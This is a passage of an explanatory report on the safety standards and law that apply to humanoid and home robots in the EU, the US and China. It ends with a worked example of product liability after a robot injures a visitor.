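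The EU listed ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, under its Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, about 19 months after the standard was published, according to IBF Solutions. An unresolved copyright question had put the listing in doubt. The EU repeals the directive on 20 January 2027, so companies that sell robots after that date will probably need a new listing or other evidence of compliance.

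In the United States, standards usually gain legal force indirectly. A regulator or court can treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### Which standard covers which robot

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installations | Risks of moving around; homes and public services | Published in 2025 |
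| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Industrial workplaces | Published in 2014, under revision |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Self-balancing robots | Published |
| ISO/CD 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public | Homes and public places; robots that an operator steers throughout | Committee draft |

Several of these exclusions appear in BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the proposal that started work on the last standard. ISO gives no publication date for the standard. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* (2026) gave a publication date of 2026 or 2027, but that forecast predates the committee draft. Further rounds of voting normally follow a committee draft, so 2028 seems more realistic.

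The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". As Robot Today explains, a manufacturer could once call an arm collaborative because of its hardware, such as joints that limit force. The assessment must now cover the robot, its task, the layout of the workplace and what people do there. An arm that is acceptable when it hands over foam blocks may be unacceptable when it holds a screwdriver. This approach makes sense for a factory but is hard to apply to a home robot, which has no fixed list of tasks.

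Designers also have more freedom to choose how reliable each safety function should be. The previous edition generally required performance level d, or less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The new edition sets a default level for each function, which designers can change after a more thorough risk assessment. It also requires a normal stop for everyday use, such as at the end of a shift, and this stop should not release the load unintentionally. IBF Solutions says this should discourage workers from using the emergency stop for routine shutdowns.

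Whether these standards cover a humanoid depends on where and how it is used. The draft for self-balancing robots will cover a humanoid that carries parts in a closed factory, but not if a remote operator steers it all day. In a kitchen, the nearest match is ISO 13482, but Robot Today notes that its drafters did not design it for walking on two legs or for decisions by AI. It fits a wheeled care robot much better. No standard closely matches a kung fu show in a shopping mall, which is neither personal care nor work in a closed workplace, and the same was true for the robots in most of the recorded humanoid accidents.

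### What EU machinery law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It applies directly in every member state, and manufacturers must meet its safety requirements whether or not a suitable standard exists.

Manufacturers can check compliance themselves for most machinery, but the European Parliament's summary lists six higher-risk categories that an independent body must assess. Two of them concern "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", either in a separate safety component or in a system built into the machine.

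Suppose a home robot uses a VLA to fold laundry and a conventional laser scanner to stop when someone comes close. The VLA does not trigger this outside assessment because it does not provide the safety function. If the manufacturer replaces the scanner with a neural network that detects people through a camera and keeps learning, the new system does trigger the assessment. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as an engineering reason to use a conventional system for the protective stop.

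A network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale is a harder case. The Regulation's definitions do not cover "self-evolving", and a manufacturer could argue that a frozen network no longer evolves. But a frozen network can fail to recognise a crouching child just as a learning one can. According to IBF Solutions, industry representatives asked for the AI provisions to be delayed until at least 24 months after work on interpreting them is complete. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Regulation did not change its starting date.

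A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. If software provides a safety function, the system must record data on its safety decisions and keep that data for a year. The machine must also keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years. These records would help investigators determine what controlled a robot when it hit someone. But the Regulation reserves them for showing national authorities that the machine complies with it, so an injured person needs another legal route to get them.

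Several general requirements are awkward for a walking humanoid:

- It must be stable enough not to fall during use.
- A power failure must not create a hazard.
- Nothing that the robot is holding may fall when the power or network connection fails.
- After a normal stop, the control system must cut power to the motors.

A standing humanoid would collapse if it followed the last rule. The Regulation also allows an operational stop, which keeps the motors powered while the system checks that the robot stays still. This could work for everyday pauses but would not help when the battery fails. If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the Regulation only requires the manufacturer to come as close as it can. A standard would normally help define how close is enough, but the one for self-balancing robots is unfinished and does not cover homes.

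The Machinery Regulation may not cover every home robot. It excludes household appliances that fall under EU laws on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is an obvious example, but a humanoid that does the laundry could be either an appliance or an ordinary machine. The electrical and radio laws also set safety requirements, though they lack the Regulation's specific rules for self-evolving systems.

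The Regulation lets a company display a robot that does not yet comply at a trade fair, exhibition or demonstration if a visible sign says so. The company must still protect people adequately during the demonstration, so a sign beside the carpet in Urumqi would not have been enough by itself.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including requirements for risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Many of these were due to apply directly to AI in machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the requirements and exempted machinery from most of the Act.

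The new date is 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission now has to write equivalent requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation, and these must also apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act until the machinery rules have their own AI standards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that a manufacturer should need one conformity assessment instead of two.

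Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo" and argues that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The gap is narrower than this suggests, because the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving systems start in January 2027. But the change does carry a risk, because the AI Act's duties would have started automatically, while the machinery version depends on the Commission finishing its text, which either the European Parliament or the Council can block.

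Much also depends on what counts as a safety component. The Omnibus defines it as a part that is meant to prevent or reduce risks, or one whose failure endangers people or property. Its introductory text says that AI meant only for convenience or automation has no safety function, which suggests that a laundry-folding VLA falls outside the definition. But if that VLA controls a 90 kg humanoid, its failure can endanger someone, so a regulator could include it under the second part of the definition. The manufacturer could cite the introductory text to argue against this.

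### The United States: workplaces, products and security bills

US law generally does not require a home-robot maker to prove that its robot is safe before selling it. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has no standard specifically for robots, but it can rely on the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. It can use an industry standard as evidence that employers should have recognised a hazard.

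The main US standard is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, published in October 2025, which adopts ISO 10218 with North American additions. According to Robot Today, it treats cyberattacks as a safety risk for the first time. A technical report, TR R15.108, gives manufacturers a way to analyse the fall hazards of legged and other self-balancing robots. Following the report is voluntary, but an employer who buys a humanoid without considering falls would struggle to claim that the danger was unknown.

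The general duty clause protects employees, but not bystanders such as a child at a show or a guest in a home. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a consumer product after it finds a serious hazard. Companies must report defects that could pose a substantial risk of injury, but this does not create a public record of every robot accident.

Recent federal bills on humanoids mostly concern where the robots come from. The *ROBOT Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is meant to reduce national security risks from humanoids made in certain countries. The *Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would put communications equipment for certain humanoids and four-legged robots on a federal list of security risks. Another bill would bar the federal government from using Chinese-made robots (Clarke, *US Lawmakers Move to Ban Chinese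 Robots from Federal Use*, 2026). A fourth would set up a commission on American competitiveness in robotics, according to The Robot Report. These bills might make it harder for a foreign company to take over a robot, but a humanoid made in the U.S. could still injure someone.

On 11 August 2026, the supervisors of San Mateo County, California, unanimously approved a resolution that requires, among other things, permits and an emergency kill switch for commercial humanoid robots, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). Because a humanoid falls when it loses power, a useful rule would also specify what the robot must do after someone presses the switch.

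California has also banned toys for children under 16 that include a companion chatbot, as National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026) reports. A toy with content filters or parental controls is still banned. The ban could apply to a small companion robot sold for play, even one too light to hurt anyone, but it does not limit how a robot moves.

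### China: a standards system and an ethics proposal

On 28 February 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released HEIS 2026, a national standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI. Robot Today reports that more than 120 research institutions, companies and industry users helped develop it. The system is a framework for many standards, covering shared terms, AI models and training data, components, complete robots, safety and ethics, and particular uses such as elder care.

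HEIS also grades a robot's intelligence from level 1 to level 5. The grade stays with the robot in every workplace, whereas ISO 10218 requires a new assessment when the task changes. A grade could help buyers compare what robots can do, but it would be a poor substitute for a safety assessment. A highly capable robot may have a heavy arm, and its owner may give it more dangerous jobs because it is capable.

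On 2 December 2026, the ministry announced a public consultation on plans for a compulsory national standard on the ethics of humanoids. This is a proposal and does not yet bind anyone. According to Global Times, it would require:

- a robot to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on;
- a user to confirm any intimate physical contact explicitly and in advance;
- a one-touch switch that turns off the robot's emotional mode;
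- a unique, tamper-proof identifier for every robot.

Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* misleadingly calls the emotional switch a "kill switch". The switch would stop the robot from acting as an affectionate companion, but it wouldn't stop the robot's arms from moving. A person frightened by a robot's movement would still need an emergency stop.

Under the consent rule, a care robot that washes or lifts someone may need that person's agreement every day, but a person with dementia may be unable to give it or may withdraw it halfway through the task. The rule's effect will depend on how the final text defines intimate contact and whom it allows to consent for someone else.

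A unique identifier would help investigators trace a robot to its maker, its owner and any recalls, which matters in a growing rental market. Investigators would still need control logs to tell whether an operator, a stored routine or an AI model caused a particular movement. The manufacturers Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech helped draft the proposal, according to Head Topics. They know the machines well but have an interest in requirements they can easily meet.

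### A visitor with a broken wrist

Suppose a family in an EU country buys a new humanoid robot in 2027. While it carries a full laundry basket, its embodied reasoning model chooses a route through the living room. Its vision-language-action (VLA) model turns the robot quickly, and the basket hits a visiting neighbour, who falls and breaks her wrist. Her losses come to €20,000. A remote operator had returned control to the AI two minutes earlier. The owner had left the robot working, although the instructions advised pausing it when guests were there.

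The neighbour's strongest claim is against the manufacturer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers anyone injured by a defective product, so she can claim even though she didn't buy the robot. She would claim under the national law that implements the directive. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that date, which is one day earlier than in the original text.

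The claimant has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court has to consider foreseeable use, which in a home surely includes use around visitors, and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

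It can be hard to prove a defect in a neural network that worked exactly as built. If the neighbour shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as camera recordings and command logs, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court presumes the same if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

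The manufacturer could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be difficult if published tests had already shown similar models failing to detect people or reacting too late. It also could not avoid liability by showing that the defect came from a software update under its control, and the terms of sale cannot limit what it owes her.

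The company that supplied the AI model may also be liable, because the Directive treats software as a product. The neighbour would have to show that the model was a defective component and that it made the robot defective. The supplier could reply that the fault lay in the robot's design. That defence would be strong if the supplier's terms forbade safety-critical use, as those of Google DeepMind's ER 2 do, and the manufacturer had used the model as its only protection against collisions. The terms are evidence of how the manufacturer should have used the model, but they cannot remove the neighbour's rights.

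If both companies are liable, she can recover the full €20,000 from either one, which can then seek a contribution from the other. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim against the importer. The Directive does not cover a free, open-source model developed outside any commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such a model into a robot remains liable for the robot.

Her claim against the remote operator depends on who the logs show was in control. If the operator had steered the basket into her, she could bring an ordinary negligence claim under national law, probably against the operator's employer. Here the AI was in control, so she would have to show that the operator was careless to hand control to it, for instance because the operator could see guests arriving. The remote service might also count as a defective component if the robot needed it for some of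 its functions.

The owner is generally not liable under the Directive, which targets businesses that make or supply products. The owner may still be liable under national negligence law for ignoring the advice to pause the robot. The result could differ between countries, and the owner might argue that a robot sold for homes should operate safely around a guest.

The manufacturer owes the neighbour the same amount even if the owner was careless, but a court could reduce the award if the neighbour was partly at fault. If it found her 25% to blame because she had deliberately stepped in front of the robot to test it, it could reduce the award to €15,000. The Directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, so someone could claim for such harm even if the defective robot never touched them. She normally has three years to sue from the time she knows, or should know, about the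 damage, the defect and who is responsible.

In the United States, the outcome would depend on the state. A bystander can often sue the maker of a defective product without proving negligence. That may not work against the model supplier, because it is less settled whether software alone counts as a product. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a pending bill that would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill defines chatbots broadly and might cover the model that talks to a robot's owner. It still might not help the neighbour, because she was a visitor and may not count as a user.
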